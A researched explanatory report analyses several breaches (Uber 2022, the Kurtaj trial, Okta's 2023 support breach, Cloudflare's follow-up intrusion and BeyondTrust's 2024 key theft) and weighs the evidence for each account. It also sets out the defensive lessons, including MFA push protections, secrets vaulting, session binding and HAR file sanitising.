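Uber's *Security update* (2022) says that malware on a contractor's personal device had exposed the contractor's Uber password, and that the attacker had probably bought the password from criminals online. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a push request to approve the login, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

Outside evidence supports the malware part of Uber's account. Vumetric's *Uber Blames LAPSUS$ Hacking Group for Recent Security Breach* (2022) reported that the security company Group-IB had already linked password-stealing malware to at least two Uber employees, in Brazil and Indonesia. Uber spoke of one contractor, so these may be different people, but the finding suggests that more than one Uber password was in circulation.

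The intruder gave two accounts. According to the New York Times, he said he had texted an Uber worker, posed as corporate IT and persuaded the worker to hand over a password. He told Corben Leo, a security researcher, that he had messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, again posing as Uber IT, and said the only way to stop the notifications was to accept one. InfoQ's *Multi-Factor Authentication Fatigue Key Factor in Uber Breach* carried this second version, which fits Uber's account well because someone receiving constant notifications would welcome an explanation. The Times version conflicts with Uber's account of where the password came from. Group-IB's finding favours Uber on this point, although Uber said only that the intruder had "likely" bought the password.

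Push flooding works because the attacker can send prompts with almost no effort, and the employee has to refuse every one. If an employee wrongly approved one prompt in a hundred, and each decision were independent, a hundred prompts would produce at least one approval about 63% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, since the employee gets tired and may begin to suspect a fault in the system.

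Nobody has established how many prompts the contractor received. *A few thoughts about Uber's breach*, a post by Cendyne on a personal security blog, repeated an allegation that there were more than a hundred. InfoQ quotes a similar figure, "call the employee 100 times at 1AM", but that remark was about earlier Lapsus$ attacks, so people may have confused the two stories. Uber wrote only that the attempts were repeated.

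A company can limit the flood of second-factor requests by locking an account after several failures; Cendyne suggests five. But anyone with an employee's password can then lock that employee out at will, though this would at least alert the company to the stolen password.

Number matching would have defeated a flood of prompts with no other contact, because a tired contractor could not have approved the login just by tapping. But if the intruder really was chatting with the contractor on WhatsApp, he could have sent the number from his login screen. Number matching is therefore much less effective when the attacker can also message the target.

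If the contractor had used a security key, the intruder would have had no prompt to send. The key has to be used on the computer that is logging in, which was the intruder's, so contacting the contractor over WhatsApp would not have been enough. Cendyne also recommends accepting connections only from devices that hold a company certificate, which would have blocked the intruder's computer even after the contractor approved the login. This is harder to arrange for contractors who work on their own computers.

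### From a contractor's login to the vault

According to Leo's account in SC Media's *Uber confirms hack in the latest access and identity nightmare*, the intruder said that once he was on the VPN, he scanned Uber's internal network and found a shared folder containing scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for automating administrative work. He wrote to Leo that one script contained "the username and password for a admin user in Thycotic", the PAM product that Uber used. He said this let him extract the secrets for AWS, Google's office software, a domain administrator, and the login services Duo and OneLogin.

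Uber neither confirmed nor denied any of the intruder's story in its updates of 15, 16 and 19 September, which do not mention Thycotic, a vault, a shared folder or WhatsApp.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Malware exposed the password and the intruder bought it | Uber called the purchase likely |
| Repeated push requests, then one approval | Uber confirmed it |
| WhatsApp message posing as Uber IT | Only the intruder's word |
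| Shared folder with PowerShell scripts | Only the intruder's word |
| Script with a vault administrator's password | Only the intruder's word |
| High-level access to Slack and Google's office software | Uber confirmed it; screenshots support it |
| Access to Uber's HackerOne bug reports | Uber confirmed it; screenshots support it |
| Access to AWS, VMware and SentinelOne consoles | Screenshots support it |
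| Secrets for Duo, OneLogin and a domain administrator | Only the intruder's word |
| Theft of source code | Only the intruder's word |

Many outlets repeated the vault story, but their reports add little evidence for it because they relied on the same message to Leo. Some also changed the details. The intruder had claimed only an administrator's account in the vault, but GitGuardian (2022), a company that sells tools for finding passwords in code, wrote of a "domain admin account for Thycotic", and 9to5Mac wrote of the password of "an Uber admin".

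The best public support for the intruder's account is a leaked screenshot that Cendyne describes, showing a password labelled "Security Response Break Glass Service Account". Companies keep emergency passwords like this in a vault, but the screenshot doesn't prove how he got it. Access to a vault would also be the simplest explanation for how one person had administrator screens from AWS, VMware and Uber's security software at once.

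Uber's version may describe the same events as the intruder's, since the "employee accounts" could be ones whose passwords the intruder took from the vault. That step was embarrassing, so Uber had an obvious reason to leave it out. Uber also did not dispute the claim after it had been in the press for three days. The vault story is probably true, but it depends on the word of someone who was boasting.

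### Why the vault password was worth more than its contents

A stolen AWS password gives access only to AWS, and only until the company changes it. An intruder with administrator access to the password vault can read all the passwords stored there, including new ones as the company changes them, until someone revokes that access. GitGuardian's Mackenzie Jackson compared the intruder's find to a master key for "every room and alarm system" an organisation owns.

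Leo said that with access to Duo, which supplied the second login factor, the intruder could bypass that factor for anything. If so, he needed only one approval from a tired contractor. SentinelOne monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. GitGuardian pointed out that someone with high privileges in SentinelOne can hide his own activity. He may also be able to control employees' machines through functions meant for incident responders.

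CyberArk's *Unpacking the Uber Breach* argues that the vault password, not the push approval, was the turning point. CyberArk makes a competing vault and was working from the intruder's story, but the argument holds if that story is true. Group-IB's finding suggests the intruder could have tried other employees if this contractor had kept refusing, but another vault administrator's password would have been much harder to get. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meaningful Learnings from the Uber Breach*, which draws on CyberArk's work, also judged that the contractor probably had no special rights, only access to a folder that ordinary staff could read.

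A vault can record every retrieval, which gives the defender an advantage over passwords scattered across files. An account that collects secrets for many unrelated systems in a short time should stand out. Cendyne suggests adding decoy credentials that no employee has reason to open, and having the system phone the security team when someone opens one. Uber has not said whether its vault raised an alarm.

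### What the intruder took

Uber wrote that the intruder downloaded some internal Slack messages and accessed or downloaded information from its finance team's invoice management tool. He also reached its dashboard at HackerOne, which handled its bug bounty reports. These reports could have been the most dangerous thing he saw, since they often explain how to exploit a flaw. The Record's *Uber confirms it is investigating cybersecurity incident* cited the researcher Sam Curry, who said the intruder had commented beneath several reports and probably had access to all of them. Uber wrote that any reports within his reach "have been remediated", which does not make clear whether it fixed the flaws before or after he could read about them.

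Uber said it had "not seen" that the intruder entered the production systems behind its apps, any user accounts, or the databases that held card numbers, bank details and trip histories. It also said it had not found that he accessed customer data stored with its cloud providers. This careful wording dates from four days after the attack, when the investigation was still under way.

The intruder claimed on Slack to have stolen two of Uber's large code repositories. Uber replied that it had reviewed its code and had not found any changes by him, but this did not address the alleged theft, since a thief can copy code without changing it. The images he sent to the New York Times included some of code repositories, which supports the claim that he could see them, but whether he copied them is unknown.

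The intruder made himself conspicuous by changing the settings of OpenDNS, a service that directs computers to the right address for a website, so that some internal sites showed an obscene picture. Robison (2022) reported in *Uber employees are being barraged with obscene images in a major hack* that at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, staff received automated text messages warning of a phishing attack, followed by an instruction to stop using Slack. Some engineers stayed on Slack to joke with him and asked him to fix a bug.

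Uber credited its existing monitoring with identifying the problem quickly. That may be true, but the intruder made himself easy to detect by announcing himself to the whole company, and Uber did not say when he first logged in. The dwell time is therefore unknown, as is whether the monitoring detected him before his announcement.

Uber responded much as Twitter had in 2020. It blocked accounts or forced password resets, disabled internal tools, replaced the keys to many internal services and froze changes to its code. Uber may have replaced so many keys because it had lost control of its vault, but doing so would also be sensible after any intrusion this wide. Robison's source still could not use Uber's systems several hours after the warning. Uber began restoring its tools the next morning and said that its public services had kept running throughout.

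Uber had made a similar mistake before. In 2016 hackers found login details on a private GitHub site that its engineers used, and used them to reach personal data on 57 million people stored at AWS. In both cases, someone who could read internal files could use the login details in them to gain much wider access. But the 2016 details led to a data store, while the 2022 ones, by the intruder's account, led to the vault, so 9to5Mac slightly overstated the similarity when it wrote that the 2022 attack used "the exact same key component".

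### The trial of Arion Kurtaj

On the evening of 22 September 2022, a week after the Slack message, City of London police raided a room at a budget hotel in Bicester, Oxfordshire, and found 17-year-old Arion Kurtaj. He was already on bail over attacks on the chip maker Nvidia and the phone company BT. The police had put him in the hotel for his own safety after other hackers revealed his identity. Bloomberg's account, republished by Insurance Journal (2023), describes an iPhone half hidden under the bed covers. Kurtaj refused to give the police its PIN.

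According to City of London Police, he faced 12 charges: six computer misuse offences, three of blackmail, two of fraud and one of failing to comply with a legal notice to unlock protected data. Psychiatrists assessed him as unfit to stand trial, so the jury at Southwark Crown Court had to decide whether he had carried out the acts, not whether he had criminal intent. Headlines that called him "convicted" were therefore imprecise. William reported in *Teen hacked Uber and Revolut during cyber crime spree, jury finds* that in August 2023 the jurors unanimously found he had carried out the acts in all 12 charges.

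Prosecutors connected Kurtaj to the attacks through internet addresses, emails, Telegram chats and a recognisable style. His lawyers argued that this evidence was too weak to show he was responsible. The jury heard the case for about seven weeks, so a court tested the evidence against him more thoroughly than the evidence against Sharp or Joseph O'Connor, who both pleaded guilty. However, Kurtaj did not testify.

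The finding establishes, as far as a court can, who broke into Uber, but not how he moved from the contractor's login to the administrator consoles, which the jury did not need to decide. Bloomberg's account of the trial does not mention a vault.

It gives more detail about the attack on Rockstar Games, the developer of Grand Theft Auto, which began the day after the Uber announcement. Prosecutors said Kurtaj got in by posing as an employee or contractor who had lost or forgotten a password. He first tried a former employee's login, which failed, and then used a contractor's account. Once he was inside, the former employee's credentials worked, and he used them to reach the part of the system where Rockstar developed its games. Rockstar's logs showed that someone had enrolled a phone of the same type and specification as the iPhone in the hotel room. Kurtaj took source code and video of an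 unreleased game, leaked some of it, and threatened on the company's Slack to release the rest.

Uber put its loss at around $2.8 million. Bloomberg also reported that Kurtaj's taunts forced the company to shut down "the entire application" for a time, which contradicts Uber's statement that its public services stayed up. Bloomberg may have confused the app with the internal tools that Uber switched off.

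Uber had attributed the attack to someone affiliated with Lapsus$, while The Record's *British court convicts two teen Lapsus$ members of hacking tech firms* described Kurtaj as a key member who acted independently in this case. Both accounts can be true because Lapsus$ was a loosely organized group.

In December 2023 the court gave Arion Kurtaj a hospital order without a time limit. The judge considered him a high risk to the public because of his skills and his desire to commit cybercrime, according to a BBC report quoted in *Lapsus$: GTA 6 hacker Arion Kurtaj sentenced to secure hospital* (Dissent, 2023). He will stay in a secure hospital unless doctors decide he is no longer a danger. Some readers mistook this for a life sentence.

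### The first secret

The intruder said the script at Uber contained the password to the company's vault for privileged credentials. The usual advice after the breach was to keep passwords out of scripts. DNV's *Frontline Insights*, for example, recommends storing privileged credentials in a vault and having scripts fetch them when they run, but a script that does this still needs a way to log in to the vault.

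A script that fetches secrets from a vault has to prove that it is entitled to them. If it uses a password, that password must be stored where the script can read it, and an intruder may be able to read it there too. Engineers call this the "secret zero" problem. After a hundred passwords are moved from files into a vault, a file may still hold the script's password to the vault, which can be more valuable than any of them.

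The problem is easy to solve when a person runs the script. Cendyne suggests having the script ask for the password each time or send the user through the company's normal login, so that the file contains nothing worth stealing. Neither method works for a job that runs unattended.

An unattended program can prove its identity to the vault with a token from the platform it runs on. A cloud provider, or a cluster manager such as Kubernetes, gives each program a signed, short-lived token that identifies its machine or job. The vault checks the signature and releases only the secrets assigned to that job. This avoids storing a password in a file, but an intruder who can run commands inside the job can request a token just as the program does. A platform administrator can often start a new job under any identity, so the vault also depends on the security of the management plane. Older servers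 outside such a platform may have no equivalent way to prove their identity.

Those servers can keep a key in a hardware chip. An intruder then can't copy the key to another machine but can still use it on that one. Alternatively, the system that installs a program can give it a token that works only once. If an intruder steals the token and uses it first, the program's attempt fails, which gives the company a warning. However, the installing system then needs standing permission to issue these tokens, which makes it an attractive target.

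All of these methods still leave a first secret somewhere, though in a place where it is harder to steal. It is just as important to limit what that secret gives access to. A script that needs one database password should have an identity that can read only that password. By the intruder's account, Uber's script had an administrator's identity. If it had been limited to a single password, his discovery in the shared folder might have been only a nuisance.

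Companies can also search their own files and code for passwords before an intruder does. Automatic scanners recognise long random strings well but have more trouble with passwords that people make up, which is what Cendyne thought the ones in the leaked Uber screenshot were.

### Shared folders in 2026

Four years later, intruders were still finding administrator passwords in shared folders. ThreatRoundup's *Stealer Log, No MFA, Domain Admin* (2026) summarised an attack on an unnamed organisation that the security company CyberProof had described in November 2026. As at Uber, the attack began with a password that malware had stolen. The password appeared in a collection of stolen logins about five days before the intruder used it to enter a remote desktop service. The organisation did not enforce a second factor there, so the intruder did not have to flood anyone with approval prompts.

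The intruder looked up domain accounts about 41,000 times, concentrating on those whose names suggested administrators, vaults, VPNs or backups. Shared folders contained files with names like "password admin.txt", along with setup scripts and a token for the organisation's security software. The intruder tried the passwords from these files, then reset and re-enabled a disabled domain administrator account and added a service account to the domain administrators group. About 270 file-transfer connections to two outside servers followed, though CyberProof could not confirm that any data left.

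Weeks into the intrusion, the intruder scanned a decoy backup server and set off an alert. Nobody had a legitimate reason to touch the decoy, so the alert did not depend on telling a real administrator's behaviour from an impostor's.

CyberProof linked the attack to a ransomware operation called The Gentlemen without explaining why, and the intruder deployed no ransomware. Its report covers one victim, so it shows that the problem persists but not how common it is.

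Deleting such a password later may not be enough. In October 2026 the security company CloudSEK described another attacker, a Gentlemen affiliate, who collected tokens, keys and database passwords from exposed code repositories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds*, developers had probably removed the secrets from the current code, but the repositories kept earlier versions, and the attacker searched those. Nobody had changed the secrets, so they still gave him access to cloud systems and databases.

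## The 2023 Okta support breach, as reported by the vendor and its customers

In the autumn of 2023, an intruder broke into Okta's customer support system. Files that customers had uploaded there contained credentials for active login sessions, and the intruder used some of them to impersonate the customers' administrators. After the 2022 breach through Sitel, outsiders had to rely mostly on Okta's summary of a report it had paid for. This time, three affected customers published their own accounts: 1Password, which makes a password manager; BeyondTrust, which sells PAM products that attackers would later target; and Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites. Okta did not control these companies' logs, so their accounts provide an independent check on Okta's version of events.

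### What a HAR file contains

A HAR (HTTP Archive) file records what a browser and a website send each other during a visit. Suppose a page in Okta's console won't load for one administrator. The support agent can't see her screen, and the fault may depend on her browser, her network or one odd setting. The agent therefore asks her to start recording in the browser, repeat the steps that fail, and upload the recording. Johnson explains in *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* that the file holds every request and response, including cookies, content and timings, and that collecting the same information by hand would take dozens of steps.

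The browser attaches the session cookie to its requests, so a HAR file containing a complete recording of those requests includes the cookie. Until the session ends, anyone who opens the file can load the cookie into another browser and act as the logged-in user. After 1Password was attacked, its security team reproduced the intruder's actions using cookies from a new HAR file made by a colleague.

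The people who ask an identity provider for help are often administrators, so Okta's support system had come to store administrator sessions, though nobody had designed it to do so.

### A password in a personal Google profile

Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traced the breach to a service account that could view and update customers' support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a company laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved to that profile. A Google profile can sync saved credentials to the user's other devices, so Okta no longer controlled who could read them. Bradbury thought the credentials most likely leaked through a compromise of the employee's personal Google account or a personal device, but did not say which.

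Browsers normally offer to save a password when someone types it into a web page, so an employee had probably been logging in to the service account by hand. An account meant for software should not require manual logins.

The employee's mistake was an ordinary one, and Okta's security depended heavily on employees not making it. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quoted Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who argued that Okta should have restricted the internet addresses that could log in to the account, changed its credentials regularly and blocked the use of personal accounts on work machines. The address restriction looks the most useful of these. *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023) lists the addresses the intruder used, most of which belonged to commercial VPN services. Allowing logins only from Okta's own servers would have blocked attempts from all of these addresses,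 even with the right password.

The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack sessions at five customers. Okta did not explain why there were only five, but many tokens had probably expired by the time the intruder found them.

### What the customers' defences stopped

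1Password was the first to notice the breach. According to its *Security Incident report* (2023), an IT team member had uploaded a HAR file from a hotel at the end of a company event. Early on 29 September, the intruder used the session recorded in that file to enter 1Password's Okta tenant with administrator rights. The intruder tried to open the IT worker's dashboard, but Okta blocked the attempt. The intruder then changed and activated a link between 1Password's Okta tenant and its Google environment, and requested a list of administrators.

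The change to the Google link was the dangerous step. Okta can accept logins from another identity provider, such as Google, so that employees don't have to log in twice. An intruder who controls the other provider can therefore log in to Okta as any user. After talking to Okta support, 1Password said the activity resembled a known campaign in which attackers take over a top-level administrator account and add a second identity provider to impersonate other users.

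But the intruder's request for a list triggered an email to the IT worker, who knew nothing about it, and this exposed the intruder. 1Password removed the link, so the intruder's attempt to log in with it on 2 October failed. Canahuati (2023), in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, wrote that the attack had not reached any user data. 1Password responded quickly, but a more careful intruder would not have triggered the email. The company later added more alerts.

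BeyondTrust had stricter rules in place. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at a support agent's request, and within 30 minutes someone was using the session from an address in Malaysia. BeyondTrust (2023) described what followed:

1. The intruder tried to open the Okta administrator console. BeyondTrust allowed this only from a company-managed device running Okta's login app, so Okta refused.
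2. The intruder tried to generate a report on users' passwords through the programming interface (API) behind the console, the channel that software uses to give a service commands.
3. The intruder tried the main dashboard and met a request for a second factor.
4. The intruder used Okta's official API to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name chosen to look like BeyondTrust's real service accounts.

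The fourth attempt succeeded because the device rule covered the console but not the API. An administrator could perform the same actions through either, but BeyondTrust could not apply the same protections to both. The company's monitoring detected the new account, and staff disabled it before the intruder could use it.

BeyondTrust's administrator logged in with a security key. This could not stop someone from using a stolen token, but it let investigators rule out a fake login page as the source of the token.

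Cloudflare discovered an intruder in its Okta tenant on 18 October. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, reported that the intruder had used a session with administrator rights and compromised two employees' Okta accounts. They credited early detection and Cloudflare's security products but did not say what first alerted the company. BeyondTrust's post also advertises the product that the company says detected the attack. Both companies had reason to make their defences look good, but Okta's timeline confirms that both were targeted and that BeyondTrust reported the attack on 2 October.

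### Eighteen days of warnings

Put together, the four companies' accounts give this sequence.

| 2023 | At the customers | At Okta |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | | The intruder enters the support system |
| 29 September | 1Password detects the intruder and tells Okta | Okta suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust detects the intruder and tells Okta | Okta begins meeting BeyondTrust as well |
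| 3 October | BeyondTrust asks Okta support to bring in the security team | |
| 11 October | BeyondTrust sets out its evidence on a call | Okta promises logs |
| 12 October | A third customer reports suspicious activity | |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust finds discrepancies in the logs | Okta receives the intruder's address from BeyondTrust |
| 16 October | | Okta uses the address to find the service account |
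| 17 October | | Okta disables the account and revokes the stolen tokens it knows of |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects the intruder | Okta warns a fourth customer and finds a gap in its logs |
| 19 October | | Okta finds more stolen files, identifies Cloudflare as the fifth target and alerts all its customers |

Okta shut the intruder out 18 days after the first report. The intruder hijacked the sessions of five customers, four of which noticed something wrong before Okta told them.

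1Password reported strange activity to Okta three days before BeyondTrust did, although Zaman and colleagues wrote that BeyondTrust was the first to notify Okta. 1Password suspected its own employee's laptop, whereas BeyondTrust had ruled out its own systems by 3 October and told Okta that the fault was probably on Okta's side.

Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company initially believed BeyondTrust's alert did not result from a breach at Okta. It was reasonable to suspect a customer's mistake at first, because weeks earlier attackers had tricked employees of two casino companies, Caesars and MGM, into resetting the second factor on Okta administrator accounts.

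In the four days to 2 October 2023, two security companies each lost control of an administrator session soon after uploading a HAR file to Okta's support system. Okta was better placed than either customer to notice the coincidence because it was meeting with both. Neither Okta nor BeyondTrust has explained why the intruder's IP address did not reach Okta's security team until 13 October, although BeyondTrust's logs had recorded it on 2 October.

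The attack on Cloudflare came on 18 October, a day after Okta had disabled the service account and revoked stolen tokens. Zaman and colleagues inferred that the intruder still had access to the support system that day. Okta's timeline suggests another explanation. Its logs had at first omitted the intruder's final hours, so Okta revoked only the tokens in the files it knew about. It found the remaining files on 19 October, the day it identified Cloudflare as a target. The intruder had probably copied Cloudflare's token in those last hours and was using it from outside. If so, the delay in the logs gave the intruder two extra days with a working administrator session.

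### Why Okta did not see the downloads

Okta was examining its logs for most of this time, but it did not find the downloads for 14 days because its support system had two ways of opening a file and logged each one differently.

A support agent normally opens an attachment from within a customer's case, and the system writes a particular type of log entry tied to that file. The intruder instead opened files from a separate Files tab, bypassing the cases, which produced a different type of entry with a different record number. Okta's investigators searched the log entries linked to the cases of customers who had complained, so they saw only people who had opened files through a case.

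BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious IP address. Okta then searched its logs for all activity from that address, regardless of how the system labeled it, and found the compromised service account.

The same quirk misled 1Password. Okta's logs showed that its support engineer had not opened the HAR file until after the attack. 1Password's security team downloaded a file from a support case to check whether the download would appear in the logs, and it did. The team concluded that nobody at Okta could have taken the file before the attack. That left malware on the 1Password employee's laptop as the leading theory, even though a scan had found none. The test was sensible, but it covered only the ordinary way of downloading a file. To rule out a download, an investigator has to test every way of reaching the file.

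### The November revision

In a report on 3 November, Bradbury described Okta's investigation as finalised. On 29 November Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everybody who used its customer support system. The only exceptions were customers on separate systems, including some for US government work.

The intruder took this list on 28 September, the first day of the breach. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023), investigators knew that the intruder had run a report in the support system, and they recreated it to see what it contained. Their version had filters on and produced a short list. In November they noticed that the intruder's downloaded file was considerably larger than theirs. When they reran the report without filters, its size was much closer to that of the intruder's file.

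Okta's security logs already contained the recorded size, so the company could have caught the error by comparing two numbers before it declared the investigation final. Still, it deserves credit for rechecking finished work and publishing an embarrassing answer.

For most people, the report contained only a name and an email address. KrebsOnSecurity reported that day that Okta put this group at nearly 97%; Okta's page now lists 99.6%. The report gave the attacker a ready-made list of people who look after Okta at thousands of companies, although names and addresses seem less dangerous than session tokens and many could be collected from LinkedIn. Okta warned the people listed to expect phishing. It also disclosed that 94% of its customers required a second factor for administrators, so about 6% did not.

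Okta's estimates of its two breaches moved in opposite directions. In 2022 it began with all 366 customers the intruder could have reached, and later narrowed the number to two. In 2023 it began with the thefts it had found in its logs. A spokesperson first spoke of about 1% of customers, or roughly 170, and the 3 November report put the number at 134. A count based on thefts already found is a minimum and can rise as more log entries are found, so it helps to check which kind of estimate a first post-mortem gives. On 20 October Okta told customers who had not heard from it that there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". This may have been literally true, since the contact list the intruder took was neither, but most readers would have understood it to mean that the intruder had nothing of theirs.

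Okta then hired the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg, which found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already reported. Okta made the full report available to customers and partners, so the public again has only Okta's summary.

### Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials

In October 2023, Zaman and colleagues wrote that Cloudflare dealt with the incident "before the threat-actors were able to establish persistence". TechTarget contrasted that claim with Cloudflare's disclosure the following February that the intruder had returned on 14 November, using credentials taken during the Okta breach, and stayed for more than a week.

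In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas wrote that the breach had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. The company meant to replace them all but missed one access token and three service accounts because staff believed nobody used them. The post does not describe how the intruder obtained these credentials through Okta.

The mistaken belief that a credential is unused is a strange reason to leave it alone. Replacing a password that a program depends on takes planning because it can break the program. But an administrator can delete an unused credential, and if it turns out to be in use, something stops working and the company finds out.

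The intruder used two of the credentials to get into Cloudflare's internal systems. They passed the company's gateway with the token, which belonged to a support tool called Moveworks. They then used a service account for Smartsheet, a planning application, to open the internal wiki and the bug tracker, Jira, where the account had administrator rights. The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access" and "secret", and read Jira tickets about bypassing the second factor and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

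On 16 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create another account that looked like a normal employee's, so that they could get back in if Cloudflare closed the first one. Six days later the intruder used administrator rights in Jira to install a remote-control program on the server that ran it. From there the intruder viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them into archives. Most of those 76 dealt with backups, remote access, identity and how Cloudflare runs its global network. Cloudflare could not tell whether the archives had left its server and assumed that they had.

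An automatic alert exposed the intruder on 23 November, two minutes after they added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. Staff disabled the Smartsheet account 35 minutes after the alert, found the account created for an invented employee within another hour, and removed the remote-control program the next day. An automatic message had also exposed the intruder at 1Password.

The intruder also tried and failed to access Cloudflare's Okta tenant, its customer dashboard and a console server in an unfinished data centre in São Paulo. Prince and colleagues credited access controls, firewall rules and security keys with stopping these attempts. CrowdStrike examined the intrusion independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare attributed the attack to a state, citing discussions with industry and government, but published no evidence.

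Four credentials led to an extensive clean-up. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. The intruder had been reading about how the network worked, and Cloudflare wanted to be sure that none of that knowledge could still be used to gain access.

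### Binding a session to a network

Okta disabled the service account, added monitoring to the support system and stopped employees from signing in to Chrome with personal profiles on company laptops. Its main change for customers was tying administrator sessions to a network location.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each run by one organisation, such as a broadband provider, a university or a hosting firm, and identified by an Autonomous System Number (ASN). When an administrator logs in, Okta records the ASN she is connecting from. Winterford explains in *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* that Okta revokes the session if a later web or API request comes from a different ASN. The administrator then has to log in again, which a thief who has only her session cookie cannot do.

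This would very likely have stopped the attacks on 1Password and BeyondTrust, where the intruder connected through hosting companies and VPN services. It also covers the API, which BeyondTrust's own rules could not. Okta's posts are inconsistent about when customers got this protection. Winterford's table lists it as on by default from 23 October 2023, but at the end of November Okta was still urging customers to switch it on.

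An attacker can get round the check by connecting from a network with the same ASN as the administrator's. Okta notes that attackers make heavy use of residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary people's home connections. A proxy on the administrator's own broadband provider would share her ASN. Okta later let customers bind sessions to the exact IP address, which is much harder to match, though everyone in an office may share one. Microsoft's *Safeguarding Dataverse sessions with IP cookie binding* states that, with a comparable feature, the server still accepts an old cookie if it comes from the same address. Neither kind of binding protects against malware on the administrator's own laptop.

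Binding sessions to a network also interrupts legitimate users. Okta describes administrators who had to log in repeatedly because a VPN and another program on the same computer made their connections appear to come from different networks. These interruptions may be why Okta introduced binding for administrators first. Okta says an ordinary user's session normally stays valid if her IP address changes after login. That session may still give access to her email and payroll.

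Okta also shortened administrator sessions, so that by default they end after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. The intruder at BeyondTrust arrived within half an hour, so the 12-hour limit would have made no difference, and the 15-minute limit would have helped only if the session had been idle for 15 minutes before the intruder used it. Just-in-time access, also added later, has a similar weakness. An administrator who records a fault in the console probably has her full rights at that moment, and an intruder who uses the stolen session quickly would have them too.

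Requiring a fresh second-factor check before each high-impact action is more promising, because an intruder with only a stolen session cookie cannot pass it. Okta announced such a check for its administrator console. The intruder at BeyondTrust gave up on the console and used the API, so the check's value depends on whether it covers both.

### Taking the token out of the file

A more direct remedy is to remove the token before anyone uploads the file. Okta's support site now has a tool that does this automatically. Okta's *Sanitizing HTTP Traces* says the tool runs on the customer's side, replaces cookie values with a fragment of a hash (a scrambled code that cannot be turned back into the cookie), and strips the signatures that make other tokens valid. It can miss a password in a field with an unusual name, and it handles only some file formats. Okta also recommends recording the fault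 from a test account, which limits the damage if the tool misses something.

Cloudflare released a free tool of its own in 2023. The makers of Chromium, the software that Chrome and several other browsers are built on, changed what the browser exports. Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default* describes a new setting that users must turn on before they can save a recording with its cookies.

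Support staff sometimes need the data these tools remove, particularly when the fault is in the login itself. Posit's *What is a HAR file?*, a help page from a data-science software maker, tells customers how to turn the sensitive data back on, because its engineers need it to diagnose most problems. An administrator who sends such a file leaves a live session on a supplier's system, much as BeyondTrust's administrator did in 2023. Employers can stop staff from sending these files. In March 2026 Cloudflare (2026) introduced a filter that recognises unsanitised HAR files as employees upload them, and either blocks the upload or sends the user to the cleaning tool first.

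Some evidence suggests that Okta applied the lesson about service accounts to its own systems. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that since late 2023 the company has required a short list of security controls from its critical software suppliers. In August 2025 attackers compromised one supplier, Salesloft Drift, and tried a stolen token on Okta's customer database at Salesforce. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempt failed because the database accepted connections only from approved addresses, the kind of restriction Goodin had recommended for the service account two years earlier. The only evidence given for this is Okta's own account, but the mechanism is simple. It suits programs better than people because a program tends to connect from the same few servers, while an administrator may need to fix something from a hotel.

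## Attacks on the privileged access products themselves, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023, BeyondTrust detected an intruder who was using a stolen Okta session. In December 2024, it told some of its customers that an intruder had reached them through its Remote Support product.

Remote Support lets help-desk staff see and control a computer remotely to fix it. A related product, Privileged Remote Access, gives administrators and outside suppliers audited access to a company's internal systems. Customers can run either product themselves or have it hosted in the cloud (Help Net Security, *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability*, 2026). A self-hosted copy runs on an appliance, a dedicated server with ready-made software from the supplier.

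### The stolen key of December 2024

BeyondTrust noticed odd behaviour in its hosted Remote Support service on 2 December 2024 and confirmed the problem on 5 December, according to CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*. That day, it revoked a stolen key, suspended the affected systems and told the customers it knew were affected. The intruder may have been inside before 2 December. CRN gives that date as the start of the attack, but it is only when BeyondTrust noticed the odd behaviour.

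The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reported what the finished investigation had found:

1. The intruder used a zero-day in another company's application to get into a BeyondTrust system on AWS.
2. From that system the intruder obtained an infrastructure API key, a secret that one program presents to another to prove it may give commands.
3. The key also worked against a separate AWS account.
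4. The intruder used it to reset passwords in the Remote Support systems of 17 customers.

Companies divide their cloud systems between accounts so that a break-in at one does not spread. A key stored in one account that also works in another undoes much of that separation. The customers' passwords, which were for local accounts kept by Remote Support itself, gave no protection because the intruder replaced them, as happened at Twitter.

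BeyondTrust's first bulletin, quoted in TechTarget's *BeyondTrust SaaS instances breached in cyber attack*, mentioned only "a limited number" of customers. The company was still revising its account on 28 January 2025, according to *BeyondTrust Remote Support SaaS Service Security Investigation*, a notice by its employee Cashin (2024). *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), an advisory from WA SOC, the Western Australian government's security centre, repeated the company's statement that the breach affected no other BeyondTrust products.

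The US Treasury was among the victims. The attackers reached some of its workstations and obtained unclassified information, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The security company Rapid7 wrote that the attackers obtained sensitive data about sanctions. Both can be true, because unclassified information about sanctions may still be valuable to a foreign government.

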